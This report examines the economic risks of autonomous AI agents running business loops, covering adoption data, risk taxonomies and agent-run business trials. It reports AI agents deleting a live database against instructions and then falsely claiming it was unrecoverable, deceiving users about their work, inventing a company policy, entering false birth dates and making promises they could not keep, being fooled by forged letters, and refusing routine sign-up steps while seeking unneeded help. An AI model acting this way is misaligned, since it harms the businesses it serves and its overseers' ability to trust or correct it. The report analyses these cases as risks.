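# Economic Risks of Autonomous AI Agents in Business, and Whether They Could Remove People from Business Decisions

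## What AI agents do in a business and what a business loop is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little direction at each step. The tools are functions that let the system interact with the outside world, for example by searching a supplier's catalogue, sending an email, changing a price on a website or paying an invoice. Companies use agents to write software, manage bookings and run marketing campaigns, and some now let agents spend money. The economic risks range from a bad order that costs one firm a few thousand dollars to an economy that no longer depends on people. Another risk, between these extremes, is that firms that keep people in charge of decisions could lose out to firms that do not, until few people make any business decisions.

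Definitions vary a little. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that gathers economic statistics, describes AI agents in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy. It reserves "agentic AI" for several agents that coordinate to divide up a larger job and work on it for longer. Either kind can place an order or issue a refund, so this report uses "agent" for both.

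A basic chatbot only produces text. Ask it how to restock a shop and it writes a plan, which a person then carries out. Fixed workflow software does act, but only by following steps a programmer set in advance, such as ordering 100 more units from the same supplier when stock falls below 20. It will place that order even if the supplier has doubled its price. An agent starts from a goal, such as keeping the shop in stock without tying up more than $5,000, and works out the steps. It might check recent sales, find the price rise, write to two other suppliers and order 60 units from the cheaper one. This flexibility makes agents useful, but it also means nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do.

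AI agents could be given much broader goals than restocking. In 2023, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed instructing an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months (cited in Hadfield and Koh, 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*). An agent that could do this would be running a business.

### One small shop, step by step

A business loop is the repeating sequence by which a firm decides what to offer, produces it, sells it, collects the money and decides how to spend it. An imaginary online shop with one owner and one agent can serve as an example.

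The agent reads search trends and product reviews and chooses a rechargeable camping lamp to sell. It writes to five manufacturers and gets a quote of $11 a lamp, delivered, for 500 lamps. It looks at what rivals charge and sets the price at $29. It spends $1,500 on advertising, writes the adverts itself and moves the budget towards the ones that sell. As orders come in, it takes payment and books the courier, and shipping and card fees come to $5 a lamp. Twenty buyers complain about a faulty charging port, and the agent refunds them. When all 500 lamps have sold, the shop has taken $14,500. It has spent $5,500 on stock, $1,500 on advertising, $2,500 on shipping and fees, and $580 on refunds, which leaves $4,420. A person or an AI agent then has to decide whether to order more lamps, try selling tents or pay the owner, and the loop starts again.

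How much of this the owner does herself depends on whether she is in the loop, on the loop, or out of the loop. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop does neither.

| Step | Owner in the loop | Owner on the loop | Owner out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a product | Picks the lamp from the agent's shortlist | Sees the choice in a report and can cancel it | Finds out what the shop sells from its website |
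| Find a supplier | Reads the quotes and signs the order | Gets an alert about each new supplier and can block it | Leaves the agent to agree terms and pay |
| Set a price | Confirms every change | Follows prices on a dashboard and can freeze them | Does not know today's price |
| Advertise | Approves each advert and its budget | Reads a sample and can pull an advert | Never sees the adverts |
| Sell | Releases each order | Looks out for odd orders and can stop a shipment | Sees no orders |
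| Handle complaints | Decides each refund | Reads the agent's replies and can take over a case | Leaves the agent's answer as the final one |
| Reinvest | Decides how to spend the $4,420 | Sees the spending plan and can veto it | Leaves the agent to commit the money to the next round |

A real owner would probably mix these. She might sign supplier contracts herself, check prices occasionally and leave couriers entirely to the agent. Reinvestment matters more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests, because it determines the product, supplier and scale with which the next round starts. An owner who decides only this step and leaves the rest to the agent still keeps a good deal of control, meaning the power to decide what the firm does and to change that decision later. An owner who approves every step can have less control than it seems if the AI has already ranked the options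 and filtered the evidence, as the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes.

People who write about "removing humans from the business cycle" mean this loop. Economists use "business cycle" for the alternation of booms and recessions across a whole economy, so "business loop" is less ambiguous.

### Who the agent acts for, and who else pays

The shop owner is the agent's principal, meaning the person or firm it acts for. A standard finding in economic research on principals who hire human agents is that no contract can cover every case. Hadfield and Koh see the same problem between AI systems and their designers. Nobody can write out a complete objective, so a system that optimises very well may still optimise for something its principal did not want.

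Delegated authority is the set of decisions that the principal lets the agent make in her name, such as placing any order under $500. It can be narrower than what the agent is technically able to do. An agent with a web browser and a saved payment card can spend up to the card's limit unless software enforces the $500 limit.

Some costs of a decision, called externalities, fall on people other than the owner and her customers. Suppose the cheapest lamp maker dumps solvent in a river. Its $11 quote doesn't include the harm to people downstream. An agent whose only goal is profit has no reason to account for that harm, and many human owners wouldn't account for it either.

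The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to owners of capital. If the shop replaces an assistant who earned $2,500 a month with an agent that costs $200 a month, $2,300 of that monthly income goes to the owner instead and $200 to the AI company. One shop doing this would not visibly change the national figure, but very many shops could lower it, unless the assistants find other work that pays as well.

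### How much firms have delegated by late 2026

Official statistics mostly count any use of AI, including an employee asking a chatbot to polish an email. By this broad measure, 20.2% of firms in OECD countries with data used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023 (OECD, 2026). The 2025 figure was 52.0% for large firms and 17.4% for small ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% of U.S. businesses from December 2025 to May 2026.

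These numbers depend heavily on the question and on who answers it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The numbers also depend on how firms are weighted. About 18% of US firms used AI in the Census data for the winter of 2025–26, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 32% when each firm is counted in proportion to its number of employees.

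The Census data also show which parts of the loop AI has reached. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of the firms that use AI apply it to sales and marketing and 45% to strategy and business development. They use it least often in sourcing, production and distribution. Of these firms, 66% use AI only to help with tasks that people already do, and most of those that have replaced tasks have replaced only a few.

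Figures for agents in particular are scarcer and come from less representative samples. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Across industries, respondents most often reported scaling up agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, which do not usually involve buying stock or setting prices.

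Shops like the imaginary one seem to be further behind in using agents. Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026), in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, surveyed just over 2,000 small and medium-sized firms that trade on digital platforms, 42% of them retailers. Of the firms that used AI, 3.6% used agents, mainly for chains of tasks such as bookings, invoices and marketing campaigns. Online platforms recruited the respondents, and about two thirds of them were Japanese, so the results cannot be generalised to all small firms. The sample probably leans towards firms that are comfortable with technology, so agent use among small firms in general may be even lower.

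EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports a much higher number, from a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by the accounting and consulting firm EY and the research firm Oxford Economics. Some 41% said that agents in their organisations could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery systems that covered most or all of their agents. The 41% figure does not measure how often agents use that permission or how large the decisions are, so it is compatible with the Census finding that most AI use still consists of help with existing tasks. But if those leaders are right about their own organisations, agents' formal authority has grown faster than the adoption figures alone would suggest.

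### From tools that read to tools that act

Surveys record what managers believe about their firms. Another approach is to look at the tools agents can use, since an agent cannot pay anybody without a payment tool or a route to one, such as a browser. Stein (2026) took this approach in *How are AI agents used?*, in work done at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

The study relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers publish small programs, called MCP servers, that each give an agent one or more tools. Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, for servers that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein removed duplicates and servers that no user had starred, used a language model to filter out entries that were not working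 MCP servers, such as documentation or unrelated code, and kept only servers with clearly defined tools. This cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, with 177,436 tools between them. The model then sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

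About 51% of the tools are for reading, 13% for reasoning and 36% for acting. But action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% at the start of the period to 65% at the end, largely because developers took up general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. This changes the risk to a business, because a tool that can click anything on a screen can go wrong in far more ways than one that can only look up a bank balance, too many to list.

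The 65% is based on downloads, so it does not measure the share of agents' work that consists of action. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and the method counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. A download shows that somebody installed a tool, perhaps to try it out, but not that an agent ever used it. The study also misses the private tools that companies build for themselves, which may include the most consequential ones.

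Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Tools for business management, finance and customer service make up 18% of the tools but only about 4% of tool downloads. The number of public servers with a tool for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

An agent can do only what its tools allow. How much it does without asking depends on how its operator configures it. Stein cites a survey of firms and developers in which 68% limited their agents' autonomy, typically allowing at most ten steps before a person intervened.

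### Agents that shop for consumers

Customers also have agents now. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that work across a user's apps. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a trial by the journalist Casey Newton, whose Dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model behind Dots, partly because Astra regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. That fault would matter a great deal to an owner on the loop, who often has little besides the agent's own account to judge its work by.

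According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, by 2 December Dots had reached subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and were on by default for large corporate customers. In one OpenAI example, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Some of the complaints in the lamp shop's inbox will therefore come from software, and the agent answering them may be dealing with another agent.

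Dots can also make payments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that keeps card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The payment system opened in November to US subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan. A person still approves each purchase by reviewing the items and the total, choosing a card and confirming with a fingerprint or face scan.

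Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free to use, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Muse is meant to act for the shopper, yet Meta would earn more when the shopper buys more, or buys from sellers who pay the cut. Hadfield and Koh raise the related possibility that shopping agents could systematically favour certain marketplaces, which would make prices a poorer guide to what people want.

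Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers and service providers have banned agents from their sites. OpenAI sees user approval of every purchase as temporary and expects users to let agents do more of the buying over time.

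## Near-term and long-run risks, and how to tell them apart

If shoppers and firms let agents do more of their buying and selling, some of the harm will stay inside the firm that uses the agent, and the rest will reach workers, whole markets and people who never dealt with an agent. The table sorts these risks into six categories. Oversight here means people's ability to learn what an agent is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it.

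| Risk | Who bears the harm | Capability it needs | How reversible it is | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses to the deploying firm | Owners, then lenders and customers | Present agents with access to money or records | Mostly reversible through refunds, insurance or cancelled orders, unless the firm fails | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |
| Failures in markets of agents | Buyers, rival firms, investors | Present agents, if many firms use them | Often reversible, though hidden overcharging is hard to repay | Moderate: experiments and earlier trading software |
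| Job loss and weak demand | Workers, then the businesses they buy from | Present agents for some tasks; far better ones for a broad fall in demand | Partly reversible through new jobs, retraining and public support | Mixed on jobs, weak on demand |
| Concentration of control | Smaller firms, customers, citizens | Present models for dependence on a supplier; better agents for running large firms | Slow and contested | Moderate for AI suppliers, mostly theoretical for agent-run firms |
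| Loss of oversight | Owners, then anyone the firm's decisions affect | Present agents that act faster than people can check | Easy early on, hard once skilled reviewers have left | Good on people trusting automation too much, thin on agents in firms |
| An economy that no longer depends on people | Nearly everyone, and first those who own little | Agents and robots that can do almost all work | Possibly irreversible | Theoretical |

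### Three tests for sorting a risk

A near-term risk is a harm that today's agents can cause and that ordinary repair, compensation or policy can reverse. A long-run risk is a harm that would require more capable or far more widespread agents and may be hard to reverse. We can tell them apart by asking how capable agents must be to cause the harm, how many firms must adopt them before it appears, and what it would take to undo it.

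Capability is the easiest of these to check. An agent with a payment card can already order 5,000 lamps instead of 500 by mistake, but no agent can yet run the mines, power stations and chip factories that an economy without people would need. These assessments go out of date quickly, so they need to be dated.

Scale of adoption matters because some harms arise only when many firms use agents. A single shop's agent can order the wrong lamps, but adoption would have to be widespread before the labour share fell visibly.

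Reversibility depends on more than whether an agent has an off switch. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that stopping an agent may be difficult if doing so would cause failures in other systems or put its user at a competitive disadvantage. A firm could be technically able to go back to human buyers and still not do it because its rivals would undercut it.

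The tests can give conflicting answers. An agent that deletes a small firm's only copy of its customer records does immediate and permanent damage, but only at that firm. Ten thousand shopping agents that all choose the same lamp could empty the warehouses, but the shortage might pass in a month. In such cases, reporting the answer to each test is more useful than insisting on "near-term" or "long-run".

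### Why the calendar sorts badly

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people who write about AI ethics use "near-term" and "long-term" to mean four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Calling a risk near-term if it begins within, say, five years would be simpler, but it would cover only the second of these. Under one definition they quote, an issue is near-term if society is grappling with it today, and long-term if it arises only, or much more, with far more advanced AI. Job loss could be both under that definition.

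They worry most that researchers who merge these meanings will overlook the lasting effects of systems already in use. Sorting business risks by date has the same weakness. It groups a practice that starts this year with refund errors and faulty invoices, even if the practice's worst effects come in fifteen years and nobody can repair them by then. It also makes the label depend on a forecast, so two economists who agree about how a harm would work but disagree about how fast AI will improve would label it differently. Neither label indicates how likely the harm is, so the table rates evidence separately.

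### A firm that stops training juniors

Suppose an accounting firm gives AI agents the routine work that trainees used to do. The firm saves money in the same year, but any harm would come much later, when the senior accountants retire.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a version of this. People in the model work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice learns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can fully write down, by working beside an expert, and becomes as skilled as that expert. Automating routine tasks raises output immediately. But each of the best experts may then need fewer novices, and the novices they no longer hire work for weaker experts instead.

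Suppose the best accountant in a city trains four juniors at a time. Once agents do half the routine work, she needs only two. The other two find jobs with a mediocre accountant who couldn't previously afford staff. Every junior still has a job, and the city's firms together produce more than before. A generation later, though, her office has produced two excellent accountants instead of four, and each of those two will train fewer juniors as well.

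In Ide's model, the juniors would pay to keep the better training places, but they have no savings, wages cannot fall below zero, and lenders cannot take future skill as collateral. The expert who cuts training places therefore doesn't bear the full cost, and part of it falls on later generations.

Ide also notes that the effect can reverse if automation frees enough of an expert's supervising time for her to take on more projects and train more juniors in total. Ide reads the early evidence on generative AI as closer to the harmful case, because employment has been weaker for junior workers than for senior ones in the occupations most exposed to AI. But the model's prediction about growth depends on which firms or mentors the displaced juniors moved to, and that evidence does not show this.

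Current agents are capable enough for firms to stop training accountants, so the capability test suggests a near-term risk. Scale and reversibility depend on how many firms do this. A single firm that regrets its decision can hire trained accountants from its competitors. If most firms have stopped training, there are few to hire, and rebuilding the supply takes years and requires mentors, who are also becoming scarce. The same practice is therefore a near-term risk for one firm and a long-run risk for the profession. If agents later learn to do the senior work too, the shortage may never reduce output, but fewer people would be able to tell whether the agents' accounts were right.

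### A sector that relies on one model supplier

If most banks in a country ran their payment and customer service agents on one company's model, they would all depend on that company. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposes indicators of such dependence in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). These cover how critical the service is, how concentrated its supply is and how easily a firm could replace it. The board found that use of generative AI for critical functions appeared limited at the time. In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that threatened the financial system, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

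Concentration looks more advanced than critical use. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June meeting of a panel drawn largely from banks, insurers and technology companies. One of the panel's working groups reported that there are few alternative models and few alternative sources of the computing power that runs them. The group based this partly on a survey of its members' professional contacts, so the finding is useful as an impression from insiders but does not measure the market.

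AI services already have short interruptions. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by the internet-testing company Ookla, which counted days when US users filed more than ten times the usual number of problem reports about a service. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot had 6 such days combined in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. The increase may overstate the decline in reliability, because the usual number is each service's median over the whole period. A service that gained many users would therefore exceed the threshold more often in the later months even if it broke down no more often than before.

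A working model can also become unavailable for legal reasons. Stanciuc (2026) reports that access to Anthropic's Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, after the US Commerce Department lifted its export controls on the model (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

An outage or a temporary ban passes the tests as a near-term risk because present systems can cause it, one sector is enough, and normal service resumes once the model is back. Dependence on the model is harder to reverse, and it can deepen over time even if the model doesn't improve. In the first year, a bank whose supplier fails can move payment queries back to the staff who used to handle them. Five years later, those staff may have left, and the bank may have built its software around one model. The supplier could then raise its prices or change its terms, and the bank would have little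 choice but to accept.

Using two suppliers helps less than it seems to. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which found that apparently independent AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. Firms with several providers may still fail together. They may also make correlated errors, where many agents make the same mistake at once, usually because they share a model or data. The Bank of England panel contrasted an outage, which can spread within minutes, with correlated errors that build up gradually and may be noticed only when somebody compares several firms.

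Policy could still keep this risk from becoming a long-run one, for example by making firms prove that they can switch suppliers. Britain already has special powers over suppliers that are critical to its financial system, but in April the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused". In August the Financial Stability Board (2026) announced that its chair, Andrew Bailey, had called on financial institutions to make sure their critical suppliers are resilient.

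### What published classifications leave out

Several researchers and public agencies have drawn up lists of AI risks. Most of these lists group risks by cause or type of harm, and they cover economic risks unevenly.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on agents and name five risks: malicious use; overreliance and disempowerment; delayed and diffuse impacts; interactions between many agents; and sub-agents, which an agent creates to do parts of its job. These risks are connected because an agent can take people out of the loop, so it may do several consequential things before anybody notices. For example, an agent might screen job applicants, interview them, make the hiring decision and then assess the people it hired. A bias in such an agent could become entrenched, and its worst effects might be visible only across many companies. Chan and colleagues also note that profit motives could make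 society dependent on agents, but they give job displacement and changes in market structure a single sentence and don't trace the effects on wages, prices or consumer demand.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest collection, with 1,725 risks extracted from 74 earlier classifications and grouped into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Economics is well represented, with subdomains for centralised power, for inequality and worse jobs, and for the devaluation of human work. The subdomain on competition covers races between AI developers and between states, but not a shop or bank that hands decisions to agents because its rivals have done so. No subdomain covers a fall in consumer demand. Only 7% of the earlier classifications include risks from several agents interacting.

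The repository's timing category records only whether a risk arises before or after deployment, so a mistaken refund and an economy without people are in the same class. Slattery and colleagues also say they could not capture how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. These interactions matter for economics because job loss, for instance, could leave more income and influence with the owners of AI companies.

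Security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) for organisations that build or use agents. It has five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires.
- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up.
- Behaviour risks include shortcuts that meet the letter of a goal and defeat its purpose, such as blocking security updates to keep a server running.
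- Structural risks are failures that spread through connected agents and tools.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace which step or component caused an outcome.

This list covers a lamp shop's agent paying a forged invoice, but not an agent that works as intended and puts an assistant out of work, because the guidance is about security within an organisation, not effects on the labour market or prices. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Firms that followed this advice would slow most of the changes in the table, but the guidance does not address what a cautious firm should do when a less cautious competitor gains customers.

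### Risks of automation and risks of agents

Some of these harms are much older than AI agents. A warehouse robot can displace workers and shift income to its owner without negotiating with anybody. One can test for this by imagining that a competent person actually examines and approves every decision the system makes. If the harm would remain, it comes from automation in general, but if it would mostly disappear, it comes from letting the agent decide and transact.

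The shop assistant loses her job either way, so job loss and weak demand are mainly risks of automation. Agents can increase both by automating more work, such as bargaining with suppliers. Losses from bad contracts or unauthorised payments depend much more on the authority given to agents. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off because the activity is recorded as a trusted agent's normal work. The Directorate also warns that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which would give sellers a reason to write descriptions for the agent instead of its owner.

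Failures in markets of agents also come from agents making decisions and transactions, but they are not entirely new. Chan and colleagues cite the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs worsened a sudden fall in share prices. Those programs only traded, but a general agent might also choose suppliers, set retail prices and hire staff, so similar feedback could appear in markets that have never had it.

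Both ordinary software and autonomous agents can concentrate control and cause a loss of oversight. A large firm can use ordinary automation to outgrow its rivals, and any complicated software can be hard to inspect. With agents, it is also possible that nobody in the firm made a particular decision or knows the reason for it.

Human approval therefore works better against some of these risks than others. It can stop a bad payment but does little for a displaced worker. Members of the Bank of England panel observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, but that this may not be practical in every setting. For example, a shop owner who can read ten supplier contracts a month can't carefully consider a thousand price changes a day.

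## What a firm can lose, and how agent-run businesses have fared

An owner who can't read a thousand price changes a day will let most through unread, and some will be wrong. Delegation can cost her money in four main ways. The agent may make small errors that accumulate over a long task, pursue its goal too literally, be deceived by a supplier or customer, or make a commitment the firm never intended.

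### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step of a job right with probability *p*, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for an agent that is 99.9% reliable.

| Steps in the job | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step | 99.99% reliable per step |
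|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

Checking greatly improves these odds. If a reviewer catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, an agent that is 99% reliable performs like one that is 99.9% reliable, and gets all 100 steps right about 90% of the time. Some errors are also easy to detect. When a card payment fails, the agent can see that it failed and try again, and if the second attempt also works 99% of the time, the step fails only once in 10,000. But an order for 5,000 lamps instead of 500 goes through without an error message, and a second agent reviewing the order may also miss the mistake if it uses the same model.

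A business doesn't need every step to be perfect, because it can fix some errors, such as a typo in an advert, for free. Suppose five of the lamp shop's 100 steps commit money the shop can't get back. The agent alone gets all five right 95% of the time. If the owner reviews only those five steps, instead of all 100, and catches nine out of ten errors, the figure rises to 99.5%.

Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that writes the wrong stock count in its notes will use that count the next day. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in nine runs out of ten but gets a tenth of the steps wrong in the other. Its average error rate is still 1%, but a bad run of 100 steps contains about ten mistakes. The firm has a bad run less often than the simple formula predicts, but loses more when it has one.

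### Literal goals, deception and unintended promises

A goal that is easy to measure can be a poor substitute for what the owner wants. Bottleneck Labs, which runs experiments with autonomous businesses, gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an iPhone app that had 61 users, along with $350 and 24 hours to grow the business "as much as possible". *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the agent couldn't get its adverts onto the main platforms. It then spent $99.50 on a campaign for 50 paid testers to raise the number of users, and the campaign encouraged the testers to buy the app, so the business was in effect paying people to become its customers. In the last 12 hours the agent also changed the price six times, finally making the app free. It finished with 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs gives the loss as $447, although the agent's own balance fell by only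 $99.50.

Agents can be deceived because they act on messages and documents from people who may gain from misleading them. During a trial in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, a vending business run by two AI agents received an official-looking document, written with AI, in which the company's board appeared to suspend all for-profit sales. The agent acting as chief executive eventually accepted it, and everything in the machine became free.

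Later agents have resisted similar tricks. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which a Fortune editor forged a letter on hotel letterhead, naming senior staff, to make a purchasing agent treat a request as officially approved, and the agent refused. But a fraudster can send many versions of a letter and needs only one to work. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed.

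An agent that can send email can also make promises without any deception, such as quoting a price, offering a refund or accepting a supplier's terms. The owner may learn of a promise only when someone asks the firm to keep it. Even if the promise is not legally binding, the firm may lose the customer by refusing.

### Losses in ordinary companies

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then told him that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones. Separation protects live data better than an instruction does,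 because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it even if it ignores what it was told.

A few months earlier, the code editor Cursor had been logging customers out when they switched computers. When one customer asked why, the company's AI support system replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription, but Cursor had no such policy. The reply spread on Reddit, some customers said they were cancelling, and one of the founders apologised. The support system could cost the company money just by sending an email, without needing a payment tool or the authority to make contracts.

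The Fortune test in 2026 came close to a third loss. About 25 editors and reporters asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference, often at the same time. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, Lichtenberg reports. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the supplies arrived barely in time. An organiser relying on its notes would have seen no problem until that evening.

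Nobody can tell from such cases how often agents cause losses, because firms have little reason to publish their mistakes and the press prefers dramatic ones. Trials in which an agent runs a whole business are more useful here, because their organizers publish failures as well as successes.

### A vending machine in a simulation

Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave when they run businesses, has produced most of these trials. Its best-known simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco to run for one simulated year. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, emails them to negotiate and order, moves stock from storage into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The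 score is the average final bank balance over five runs.

Some simulated suppliers try to cheat by quoting unreasonable prices or delivering something other than what they offered. Honest suppliers still bargain hard, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If each message were a step and the agent were 99.9% reliable, it would finish 3,000 steps without an error only 5% of the time. A profitable year therefore depends heavily on how well the agent recovers from its mistakes.

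In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by negotiating persistently or switching suppliers. The record balance has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, according to the research group Epoch AI. Astra earned about a quarter of that. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, reaching that figure would take nearly five years, but progress can come in jumps, as Astra's lead of more than $4,000 over the next model shows. The $63,000 is an estimate of what a good plan could earn, and a person who actually spent a year negotiating with simulated suppliers might earn less.

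The balance leaves out the cost of running the model. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, a run would cost $600 to $1,000. Astra could easily afford this, but it would wipe out a weak model's profit.

### Fifteen new companies in 77 hours

Andon Labs' newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), replaced the simulated customers with real ones. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business and had to come up with the ideas themselves. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

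In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, email and a browser, and the agent could create sub-agents. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers. Refunds had to be easy, products had to arrive within 24 hours, and the business had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

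| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 before the cost of running the models. Because the benchmark ranks models by profit, Astra came first despite selling nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), adds that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. Still, an agent that spent nothing would have beaten every model in the table. In Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, an agent that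 does nothing uses up its $500 in 250 days and goes bankrupt.

Fable's highest-revenue idea was printing funeral programmes for same-day delivery. That business made two sales for a total of $338 but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. Another business sold builders four reports on whether their plans met energy rules, for $316 in total, and lost $134. In both cases Fable found something strangers would pay for but spent too much to reach them.

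All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales instead of 11, and roughly $940 more revenue at Fable's average price. Its five businesses lost $1,013 in total, so the extra revenue would have nearly covered their losses if the additional customers had cost nothing to serve. Losses this small can look worse than they are, since a better web page might have removed most of them.

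The models also differed in what they would do to complete the routine steps of starting a company. Astra refused to agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses and asked for a person's help 21 times, although the rules allowed none. Neon completed tasks that the other models tried to pass to a person, but Faisal reports that it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. A firm that wants an agent to work without help may therefore get one that makes false statements and unintended promises in the firm's name.

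### Seven agents and $12,431 in invoices

Bottleneck Labs set fewer rules in the experiment described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026). It gave each of seven models a bank account with $300, an email address, a way to take card payments and an unlocked computer for 72 hours, and told them to "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

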